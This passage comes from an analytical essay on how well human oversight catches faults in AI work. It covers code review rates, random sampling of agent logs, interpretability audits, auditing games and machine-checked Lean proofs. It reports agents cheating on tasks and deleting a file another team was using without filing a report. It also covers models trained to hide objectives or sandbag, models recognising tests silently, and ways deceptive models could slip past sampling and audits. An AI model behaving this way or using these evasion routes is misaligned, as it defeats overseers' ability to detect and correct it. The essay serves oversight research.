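This is the best evidence against the view that less thorough human review must let in many more faults. It covers 196,212 changes over 28 months of real work, while the experiments used small tasks with planted errors. If the new code had broken the company's product much more often, developers would probably have reverted more of it. The AI tools may have written better code than people feared, or the automated reviewers may have caught the faults that people no longer caught.

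A revert rate can stay flat while more faults go unnoticed, because developers revert a change only after somebody notices a fault and decides that undoing the change is better than repairing or tolerating it. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of 1,000 changes are faulty and that people notice and revert 40% of the faulty ones. They revert 20 changes, or 2%, and miss 30 faulty ones. If output doubles, the faulty share rises to 8%, and people notice and revert only a quarter of the faulty changes, they revert 40 of 2,000, which is still 2%, and miss 120. The flat rate at the company could therefore mean that fault and detection rates held steady, or that faults became more common and people caught a smaller share of them.

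Reversion is a good measure of faults that stop something from working. It is less useful for detecting that a program silently ignores refunds, and even less so for a security flaw that nobody has exploited, like the one that apparently stayed in PHP for ten years. Output was also highest at the end of the study, which left the least time for faults to appear. The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its use, so other companies may do less well.

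Reviewers elsewhere also seem to be paying less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a 2026 study of the public code of 224 AI developers and other organisations with AI projects, compared code changes that showed traces of AI use with those that did not. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes without such traces. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically eight percentage points lower. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on AI-assisted changes and to 46% on the others. Because comments fell nearly as much on the others, trust in AI-written code is probably not the only cause. Overloaded reviewers might be commenting less on everything, and some of the changes without traces may also contain AI-written code.

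In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand proposed changes or guide their review. Interviews suggested that people were turning to AI reviewers because the volume of changes was growing. Most developers also checked whether the AI's comments were valid, which takes up some of the time saved.

### Catching one fault among many

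Defenders of human oversight can reasonably reply to these low detection rates that people do not need to catch every instance of misbehavior. If a model tends to misbehave, one clear case would be enough to start an investigation, and an AI system that does thousands of tasks gives people many chances to find one.

Suppose the work contains *N* instances of a fault, and people read a random share *r* of the work and catch a share *d* of the instances they read. If the catches are independent, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *r* × *d*)^*N*. With 500 instances, 2% of the work read and 40% of the faults in it caught, each instance has a 0.8% chance of being caught, and the chance of catching at least one is 98%. A detection rate that would be very poor for checking a budget therefore looks adequate for catching at least one instance.

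The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

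The table applies the same assumptions to 1,000 runs by each of five models. Gray Swan's page gives the rate for Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan's rates for the other four come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Chance of a catch after reading 20 of 1,000 runs | Runs to read for a 95% chance |
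|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Over 99% | 11 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 48% | 93 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 28% | 182 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 6% | 935 |

Reading logs at random works very well for a model that cheats half the time, because people need to read only a handful. For GPT-6.2 Astra they would have to read 935, and some logs run to millions of tokens. The less often a model misbehaves, the more logs people have to read at random to catch it. Cheating may also be much rarer or more common in real work than in Gray Swan's scenarios. Published rates can also be too low, because they include only the cheating that was detected. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its own counts as lower bounds because its AI monitor may miss some cases.

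Readers also raise false alarms. If they wrongly flag 5% of honest runs, reading 935 runs by GPT-6.2 Astra would produce about 46 false alarms and three correct flags. Someone would then have to tell them apart, and the model's developer may be able to argue that each correct flag was a misunderstanding.

#### When the faults are linked

The assumption that readers catch each instance independently matters even more than the assumed number of instances. Suppose all 500 instances use the same trick, and there is a 40% chance that readers always recognise it and a 60% chance that they never do. The average detection rate is still 40%, but the chance of catching at least one instance drops from 98% to 40%, and reading more logs would not raise it.

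In a less extreme case, every instance is as hard to see as the hardest defect in the programming study, which people fixed 8% of the time. The chance of a catch is then 55%.

Faults can also cluster in one place. If all 500 are in one of 50 projects, and people read one whole project chosen at random, they have at most a 2% chance of finding any. An average cheating rate can hide such clustering. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one of 25 scenarios, and never in the others, would have an average rate of 0.8%. People who sampled only other kinds of task would never see it cheat.

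Copies of the same model probably make correlated errors, since they have the same weights and training. This common source makes catching one error informative about the others, but it also makes it more likely that readers will miss them all. Using readers with different knowledge and sampling every kind of task would help more than reading additional logs in the same way.

#### Honest mistakes and deception

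The argument is also much weaker for honest mistakes than for deliberate misbehaviour. If an agent has made 500 unrelated mistakes in a company's accounts, finding one leaves 499, so the company needs a high detection rate or a way to prevent the mistakes. If an agent has deliberately falsified 500 entries, finding one and proving that it was deliberate gives the company a reason to stop using the agent and check everything it has done.

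In both cases, it matters how soon people catch the problem. If each instance has a 0.8% chance of discovery, people will first catch one at the 125th instance on average. That delay may be acceptable if the agent is padding its reports, but not if the first instance can do irreversible damage.

Deception makes the numbers in the formula less reliable. Honest mistakes are no more likely in work that nobody checks, so a random sample gives a fair estimate of how common they are. A deceptive model could act only when the stakes were high, or choose faults that people tend to miss. Both *N* and *d* would then be lower than tests on ordinary mistakes suggest. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that auditors of research transcripts often missed deliberate faults.

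A reader who finds a fault in a log may not be able to tell what kind of fault it is. The agent that deleted another team's file might have failed to check whether anyone was using it, or it might have known that someone was and deleted it anyway to finish its task. The deletion would look the same in both cases, and the agent's reasoning trace would show which had happened only if the trace was faithful.

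## Auditing the internals of AI models

A neural network can contain billions of numbers, learned during training, that nobody has labelled. People can struggle to spot mistakes even in a model with only three numbers, each explained in plain English.

### Pricing flats with an open model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 people used a simple model to help them estimate the sale prices of flats in New York. The model had two versions. The smaller one added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. The larger one used six more inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some people saw the coefficients, the numbers that the model multiplies its inputs by, while others saw only the price it produced. Everyone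 saw the same facts about each flat, and the two versions gave the same rounded price for every flat but one.

The model prices ordinary flats well but ignores the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. It prices a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms at $1.19 million, although it sold for $649,000. The researchers also invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model prices at about $1.5 million. Anyone who could see the coefficients could have calculated that the model adds $1,050,000 for the bathrooms alone.

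In the first experiment, people guessed the price the model would predict for each flat, saw the model's prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were about 0.9 standard deviations better at guessing its predictions. People shown the coefficients of the eight-input model were worse at this than any other group. On ordinary flats, people followed the two-input model with visible coefficients no more closely than the eight-input model with hidden ones, though they would have done better to accept the model's prices.

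On the flat with three bathrooms, people who saw the coefficients corrected the model's price *less* than people who did not.

| Experiment | People | What was different | How much less people corrected the price when they saw the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,250 | New York prices | 0.19 standard deviations |
| Second | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, close to typical US prices | 0.34 |
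| Third | 1,000 | People priced every flat before they met the model | 0.01 |
| Fourth, without a warning | 397 | People did not guess the model's price first | 0.37 |
| Fourth, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual mix of rooms | 0.00 |

(These effect sizes follow from the paper's test statistics and group sizes. The first two experiments also included people who had no model at all.)

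The harm is modest, at 0.37 standard deviations. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who had not seen the coefficients would correct the price more about 60% of the time. The first two experiments found no clear difference in how much people corrected the model's price for the real flat with two bathrooms.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the flat itself. In the third experiment, people had already thought about each flat before they saw the model, and the harm nearly disappeared. But they also saw their own first estimate when they gave their final one, which could have pulled their answers away from the model's price. The fourth experiment tested the distraction theory more directly, and the warning removed the effect for this flat. For an even stranger flat, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the effect was 0.35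 without the warning and 0.16 with it. The 0.16 could be due to chance, but some harm may remain even with the warning.

The participants were lay people recruited online and paid between $1 and $2.50. A property valuer might have noticed the bathrooms immediately. The participants were also estimating prices, whereas an auditor looks for faults. Still, the result resembles that of the spreadsheet experiment in which students who could see the formulas found no more errors than students who had only the numbers.

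The researchers used the model's coefficients to choose the unusual flats. The coefficients showed that the model adds $350,000 to its estimate for every extra bathroom, so the researchers knew what kind of flat it would misprice. Seeing the coefficients was therefore very useful for finding a weakness in the model, but slightly harmful for judging one price at a time.

### Where a network differs from a spreadsheet

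An auditor can repeat every calculation in a neural network exactly, as in a spreadsheet, but the network lacks most of what makes a spreadsheet checkable.

| Question | The wall sheet | A neural network |
|---|---|---|
| What does this step represent? | The label beside the cell gives the answer. | Researchers have to infer it from how the network behaves. |
| What should the step contain? | The contractor's instructions give the prices and rates. | Nobody has specified a value for any single weight. |
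| What does the step affect? | The few cells that refer to it | Potentially everything the network computes afterwards |
| How many steps are there? | Ten cells | Billions of weights |

A weight of 0.013 can't be wrong in the way the formula in B8 is, by contradicting its label. Developers specify how a model as a whole should behave, for example that it should not deceive its users, so an auditor can call part of a network faulty only by showing that it contributes to bad behaviour.

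The faults auditors want to find in a network are closer to what spreadsheet researchers call planning errors than to execution errors. Aurigemma and Panko's students found only 48% of planning errors, even with labels and a written description.

Auditors also depend on someone translating the numbers into concepts. Researchers first tried to interpret individual neurons, the units in a network that each combine many incoming numbers into a single activation. They hoped each neuron would respond to one recognisable thing. Anthropic (2023) reported that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs, and gave the example of a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

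The usual remedy has been a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations at some point in the model as a combination of "features", with only a few active at a time. It is trained to rebuild the original activations from those few features. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and give it a name, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge".

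The translation of a network's internals into readable features can be wrong even when the network does what the auditor thinks it should. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), a paper about causal claims in this field, cites an experiment in which Leask and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the larger autoencoder's features were absent from the smaller one, and some of the larger one's features were combinations of the smaller one's. Two auditors could therefore inspect the same model using different lists of features, with no obvious way to tell which list was right.

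Researchers often check a translation by changing a feature and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. The test is sensible, but Lin and Liu argue that people read too much into it. They cite Makelov and colleagues, who changed a model's activations in the direction that seemed to carry a feature and got the expected change in behaviour. Changing the activations in an unrelated direction had the same effect, so the test had not shown that the model normally relied on the first direction. Eight of the ten well-known papers Lin and Liu examined relied wholly or partly on such results to support causal claims. Lin and Liu chose the ten deliberately, so this doesn't show how common the problem is.

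The equivalent for the wall sheet would be a missing label column, with the labels guessed by a second program. If that program wrote "brick price" beside the price of lava rock, B8 would look correct, and even a very careful inspector could miss the error.

### Neurons that people can read

In late 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on single neurons too early. In the October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls how bad the outlook was in 2023. In one study of a small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In another project, started by Cammarata at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

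An essay by Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, gives very different figures for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. It counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things apparently started with one idea and expanded from it. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

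Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job. But other evidence supports it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do. In Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron did. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since random text is usually unrelated to the description. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons do mix unrelated things.

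In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron pushes a model towards the word "John" both when the subject is a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The contexts that activate this neuron look unrelated, but its effect on the output is simple. An automated description of when it activates does not mention John, so an auditor who relied on that description would have missed this effect.

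If this work holds up, auditors could study the model's own neurons without first training a second network that may leave something out. Two auditors would have the same list of neurons, as two spreadsheet inspectors have the same cells. They could also compare each neuron before and after additional training and start with the ones that changed.

Describing a model's neurons would not give auditors a specification of what the model should do. An auditor who knows that a neuron promotes the word "John" still doesn't know whether the model should say "John" in a given context. Somebody also has to write the descriptions, and some will be wrong. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading AI companies knows whether the results apply to those companies' own models.

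### Ten thousand hours for one reading

Readable parts are of limited use to a human inspector if there are too many to read. *i am the golden gate bridge*, a 2024 discussion of Anthropic's work, describes how the company found millions of concepts inside Claude Sonnet, then its mid-sized model. At 100 an hour, the pace used earlier for formulas, reading one million of them once would take 10,000 hours. An inspector working four hours a day, 220 days a year, would need more than 11 years, slightly longer than it would take to read every unique formula in the Enron spreadsheets.

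Inspecting single neurons doesn't make the job much shorter. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to the Goodfire work, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model needs to process one token with almost no loss of accuracy. In Google's Gemma 3 family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. The published percentages imply that the largest has about 1.3 million neurons. At about 100 neurons an hour, an inspector would need 13,000 hours to read them all once, and nearly 2,900 hours to read only those that matter for a single token.

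If 2% to 4% of this model's poles were also impossible to understand, that would leave 50,000 to 100,000 of them. (This is only an illustration, because Cammarata's estimate comes from a different model.)

These figures cover reading the descriptions but not checking them, and they leave out the connections between parts, where a lot of bad behaviour would be. Suppose a model gives honest feedback to most people but only praise to researchers at Anthropic. It may have features for Anthropic, for research and for praise, which a good model would have too. An inspector who read the three descriptions would find nothing wrong, because the fault is in how the model combines the features. One million features form about 500 billion pairs, and a behaviour may depend on many more than two features. Developers also retrain their models often, so the reading might be out of date long before anyone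 finished it.

Auditors therefore start with a suspicion or a strange answer. They may suspect that a model is hiding something or favouring a particular company and look for features connected with that, or they may try to trace what led to the strange answer. This saves them from reading most of the internals and gives them a usable specification to check the internals against, such as "the model should not secretly favour one company". But they are unlikely to find a fault that nobody thought to look for.

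Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully understanding networks by breaking them into parts. It now puts more effort into catching misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of particular incidents. Lindsey's main reason is that safety work needs these things now, but they are also tasks that a small team can finish.

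### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and see whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it.

The best-known game with human auditors took place at Anthropic in March 2025. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from the systems that rated its answers in training, including by exploiting those systems' flaws, and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model, and the three with access to its weights and training data discovered the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not.

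The three successful teams had access to both the internals and the training data. The training data may have been at least as useful as the internals, and four teams are too few to separate their effects. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a second game, in which auditors had to identify models that were deliberately doing badly on tests. Access to a model's inputs and outputs was again not enough.

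Auditing games with human players are expensive, and people can't replay one once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. They trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They then trained the models further to make them less likely to disclose their hidden behaviour.

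The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is now more than a year old. It could always chat with the model it investigated, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations for every combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Does it use the model's internals? | Success rate |
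|---|---|---|
| Having the model continue many pieces of raw text | No | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's side of many conversations | No | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of many of the model's replies | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | No | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools have no access to the model's internals. They work by putting the model in situations that its training to keep quiet did not cover well, and a helper model writes many varied prompts for each tool. Without the helper, the tools gave no benefit, because the auditor rarely used them well.

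Tools that read or adjusted activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit. These models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had then undergone the milder form of training against confessing. On models that had undergone the stronger form, the tools lowered the average success rate by three or four percentage points.

Sparse autoencoders were useful for one of the models with a hidden bias against AI regulation. The auditor found the bias in only one of 16 runs by chatting with the model, but in eight when it could see which features were active. Several of those features concerned AI policy and criticism of government. Two of the tools that didn't use internals worked better, and the auditor found the bias in 15 of 16 runs with each.

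Auditors often missed the problem even when they saw the right evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. Its active features included one for the format of inputs and outputs in competitive programming, a strong clue. The auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for cheating. Some programmers in the study of coding agents made a similar mistake.

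The success rates probably overstate how well the auditor would do in a real audit, because it knew that every model had a hidden behaviour and was not penalised for its nine wrong guesses. In a real audit, somebody would have to investigate all ten suspicions, and the model might have no hidden behaviour at all. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, show that false alarms are a serious problem for AI auditors. When they rewarded auditors in simple ways for finding trouble, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings. Rosu and Wang had to include models with nothing planted in them to keep false alarms low.

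A stronger auditor might also make better use of the internals, so *AuditBench* is better evidence of how useful these tools were to one small model than of how much information the internals contain.

### Planted behaviours and natural ones

Errors planted in spreadsheets tend to be easier to find than natural ones, and the same may be true of behaviours that researchers plant in a model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model for one narrow purpose changes a small, readable part of its internals. A behaviour that developed gradually over ordinary training could be spread much more widely.

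Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, explain why planted behaviours can stand out so clearly. In one game, researchers trained a model to keep a particular word secret. An auditor can find the word by looking at which concepts are active just before the model replies and picking out any unrelated to the conversation. Natural behaviours seldom activate such an obviously unrelated concept, because something in the conversation usually causes them.

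In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues published a method for studying natural behaviours. They give a model tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and collect 30 answers to each. An AI investigator picks out unexpected behaviour and suggests a cause. It then edits the prompt to remove the suspected cause, collects new answers and checks whether the behaviour becomes less common. Each investigation tries 5 to 15 edits and costs one or two dollars.

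For example, when given some code to explain, Google's Gemma 3 27B described randomNum(10, 2) as returning whole numbers from 2 to 9. The function actually returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. The investigator suspected that the names of its two inputs, "max" and "min", had caused the error. Gemma made the error in 26 of 30 answers with those names, and in 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

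The same approach works on the wall sheet. If an auditor changes the price of lava rock from $3 to $5, the bid for a brick wall rises from $1,714.29 to $2,400. The auditor then knows, without reading a formula, that the bid depends on a price that shouldn't affect it.

The edits can also be used to test tools for examining a model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues gave AI agents a conversation and a proposed edit to it, and asked them to estimate how likely the edit was to change the model's behaviour. Some agents had only the conversation and the edit, while others could also use one of three tools to examine the model's activations. One tool was a sparse autoencoder, and the other two produced descriptions in ordinary language. If a tool explained why the model behaved as it did, agents with that tool should have predicted better than agents without one.

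None of the tools helped. This held for two target models and for agents from three companies, and it did not change when another AI model spent a night trying to improve how the agents used the tools. Several of the researchers had helped develop the tools, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

The outputs usually mentioned both the possible cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. One tool's outputs stated a causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where there was one. In the randomNum example, an auditor might learn that the model was representing both a maximum and a range of numbers, which is fairly obvious from the prompt.

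This is the best evidence so far against relying on these tools to explain ordinary behaviour, but it has important limits. The test includes only behaviours that an auditor can switch on or off by editing a prompt, without these tools. The tools would be most valuable where no such edit exists. The test also covers only tools that read activations, and methods that trace the connections between parts of a network might do better.

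### What internals can reveal

The strongest argument for examining a model's internals is that its outputs may not contain the information an auditor needs. For instance, a model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested but never mention this in its answers, in which case reading more of them would not help.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. One part of the tool turns a set of activations into a written description, and the other is trained to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, which encourages informative descriptions. In the audit, some descriptions indicated that Claude believed it was being evaluated when it had not said so, and the researchers supported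 this finding with other methods.

They needed to, because a description can be good enough for rebuilding the activations and still be false. This tool was also one of the two description-writing tools that later failed to improve predictions about natural behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues re-examined four published cases in which it had suggested a cause for a model's behaviour, and found that Claude could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This weakens the case for the tool as a source of new ideas, but is less relevant to using it to check whether a model believed, without saying so, that it was being tested.

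Auditors also need such tools more as reasoning traces become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Examining a model's internals can also reveal that a fix only appears to work. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and check the result by asking it questions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined the neurons of several such models and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. They also found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models with additional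 training, though neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for that task.

An auditor looking for deliberate deception may need only one true finding, as with agents' logs. If a developer can confirm that a model behaved well because it recognised a test, the developer has reason to distrust the model's other test results. But false alarms could make the search impractical. If the search wrongly flagged one feature in a thousand, an auditor with a million features would have a thousand false leads.

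Finding nothing in an audit is much weaker evidence than finding a hidden behaviour. On the models in *AuditBench* that were hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%. If a model has a 50% chance of hiding a behaviour that is this hard to detect, one audit that finds nothing, by an auditor with that success rate and no false alarms, lowers the chance only to 44%.

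## Reducing how much people have to read

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines long. One person reading 100 lines an hour, four hours a day and 220 days a year, would need 193 years to read it. Other people confirmed within a day that it was correct, although they can't have read more than a tiny part of it.

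They could do this because the proof is in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. People had to read only enough to check what the computer could not, mainly whether the theorem was the right one.

### What the kernel checks

Lean relies on a small program called the kernel, which *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes as the trusted component that has to check every proof. The kernel works through a file's definitions and theorems in order. For each theorem, it checks that every step of the proof follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or theorems it has already accepted, and that the proof concludes with exactly the theorem's statement.

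Suppose an earlier theorem states that every multiple of 4 is even, and a proof uses it to conclude that 12 is even. The proof must then include a proof that 12 is a multiple of 4. If it includes a proof that 12 is a multiple of 3 instead, the kernel rejects it.

The kernel does not have to find the proof, which is the hard part. It applies the same rules whether the author is a professor or an AI model, and regardless of how the author thought of the argument.

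People still have to read the theorem's statement, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms, which are statements the kernel accepts without proof. Anyone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis by adding it as an axiom. Rute (2025), in a discussion among Lean users, wrote that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Rute also warned of a simpler trick, putting contradictory assumptions before the theorem. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the proof would be valid but wouldn't show that the theorem's conclusion is true.

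### One definition and 17 million lines

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things people checked: that the statement was right, the code compiled, the code proved that statement, and the proof was valid.

The statement came from Mathlib, a library of mathematics in Lean that its users have vetted. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the statement, which fits on one long line. In words, if the Riemann zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½.

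Even a line this short needs careful reading. The definition excludes the negative numbers −2(*n* + 1), which is right only because *n* starts at 0 in Lean. It also excludes 1, where the zeta function has no value, because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere and Mathlib assigns one there. A number theorist who didn't know Lean might find both details odd.

The line also depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which depends on other definitions. One of Sutherland's checks covered 51,692 declarations behind the proof's five main theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis. But people had reasons to trust Mathlib's definitions before November. Sixteen months earlier, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. In the same project, they had proved a classical theorem about prime numbers,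 which would have been difficult if they had defined the functions wrongly. Sutherland also confirmed that the Mathlib files behind Alpöge's proof were identical to the official ones, so nobody had changed a definition to make the proof easier.

Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Volunteers also wrote a separate file containing only the statement and importing only Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. One of the programs, Comparator, also takes a list of permitted axioms, and the proof used only Lean's three standard ones.

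For the last check, people exported the proof to a file with no runnable code, in case something in the original interfered with the check. They then checked it with several independently written kernels. On Sutherland's machines, one kernel took 28 minutes and another took just over three.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports a separate check, run from the published files on computers at the University of Waterloo. Rubinstein scanned the source for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption, explained why the five statements mean what they should, and published the scripts so that others could repeat the checks. All the checks passed.

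On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of only 76,000 lines, also written with Claude. Its five theorem statements were identical to the originals, so nobody had to audit them again. Rubinstein's computers compared the statements and ran six kernels on the new proof in five hours, while a person reading 100 lines an hour would have needed 760 hours to read it.

Understanding the proof takes much longer. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to it with help from three AI systems. By 22 November the draft was 265 pages long, and it still reduced the Riemann hypothesis to 13 other statements without proving any of them outright. These gaps keep readers from fully understanding why the theorem is true, though they don't make it any less certain.

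### Errors in the checker

A bug in the kernel could cause it to accept a false proof. According to Breitner, people had found very few serious bugs like this until 2026, when AI models became good at finding them in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people also worried that an AI model might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof it had been asked for. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try this unless somebody told it to. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* still groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends the strictest checks for them.

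The usual protection against a kernel bug is to run several kernels written by different people, hoping they don't share the bug. Lean's developers have now added a stronger protection, a kernel called con-leche that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a proof of a false statement, assuming ordinary set theory is consistent (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote the kernel and its proof under Breitner's supervision.

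Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so the argument is a little circular. But for a false theorem to pass, the official kernel would need to have accepted an invalid proof about con-leche, and con-leche would need a bug that affected that theorem. This is much less likely than a bug in one unverified program.

Con-leche could also go wrong because of an error in the software that turns its code into a running program. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and then proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A translation protects against faults in the surrounding software but not against gaps in the shared design. For example, older versions of both kernels could not check the Riemann proof because neither supported one kind of definition in it. This did no harm because the kernels left the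 proof unchecked rather than wrongly accepting it, and a newer version of con-leche accepted it the same day.

### Fifteen thousand pages that experts could read

Machine checking can also show what readers have missed in a human-written proof. Groups are mathematical descriptions of symmetry, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians proved the theorem that classifies them, in roughly 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof in Lean. After 24 days they had a complete proof of 43.1 million lines.

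The work exposed many problems in the published articles. Most were minor, such as typographical errors, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record that it had to resolve. The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification needs. Its 1986 proof relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples (Cook, 2026, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*). Axiom proved the theorem another way.

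虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, names the author of the 1986 proof as Walter and gives one of the counterexamples, a group called PSL₂(49). It also reports that mathematicians announced the classification as complete in 1983, although it still had a gap, which a 1,221-page work filled in 2004. The gap in Walter's proof stayed in print for 40 years, even though experts had found and repaired this other large one.

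This case is good evidence that errors can survive for decades in important, public work, but it doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many errors mathematicians had already corrected or how many people read Walter's argument closely. The 34 could also be an undercount, because an agent that replaces a flawed step with a sound one may never reveal that the published step was wrong.

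The flaw resembles the spreadsheet errors that changed no result. The classification was true, so the mathematicians who had used it for decades were not misled, though they had less reason to believe it than they thought.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A kernel does not check whether a theorem states what people intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with a short Lean definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is never equal to *cⁿ* when *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. But in Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The kernel would therefore accept a short proof that this "Fermat's Last Theorem" is false.

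Anthropic published a Lean proof of the real theorem in September 2026. Its statement of the theorem, as quoted in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026), avoids the problem by requiring *a*, *b* and *c* to be greater than 0.

A mistake in a definition is more dangerous if it makes a theorem easier to prove, because the proof succeeds and nothing seems wrong. If the mistake makes the theorem false instead, anyone who tries to prove it will fail and probably look for the reason.

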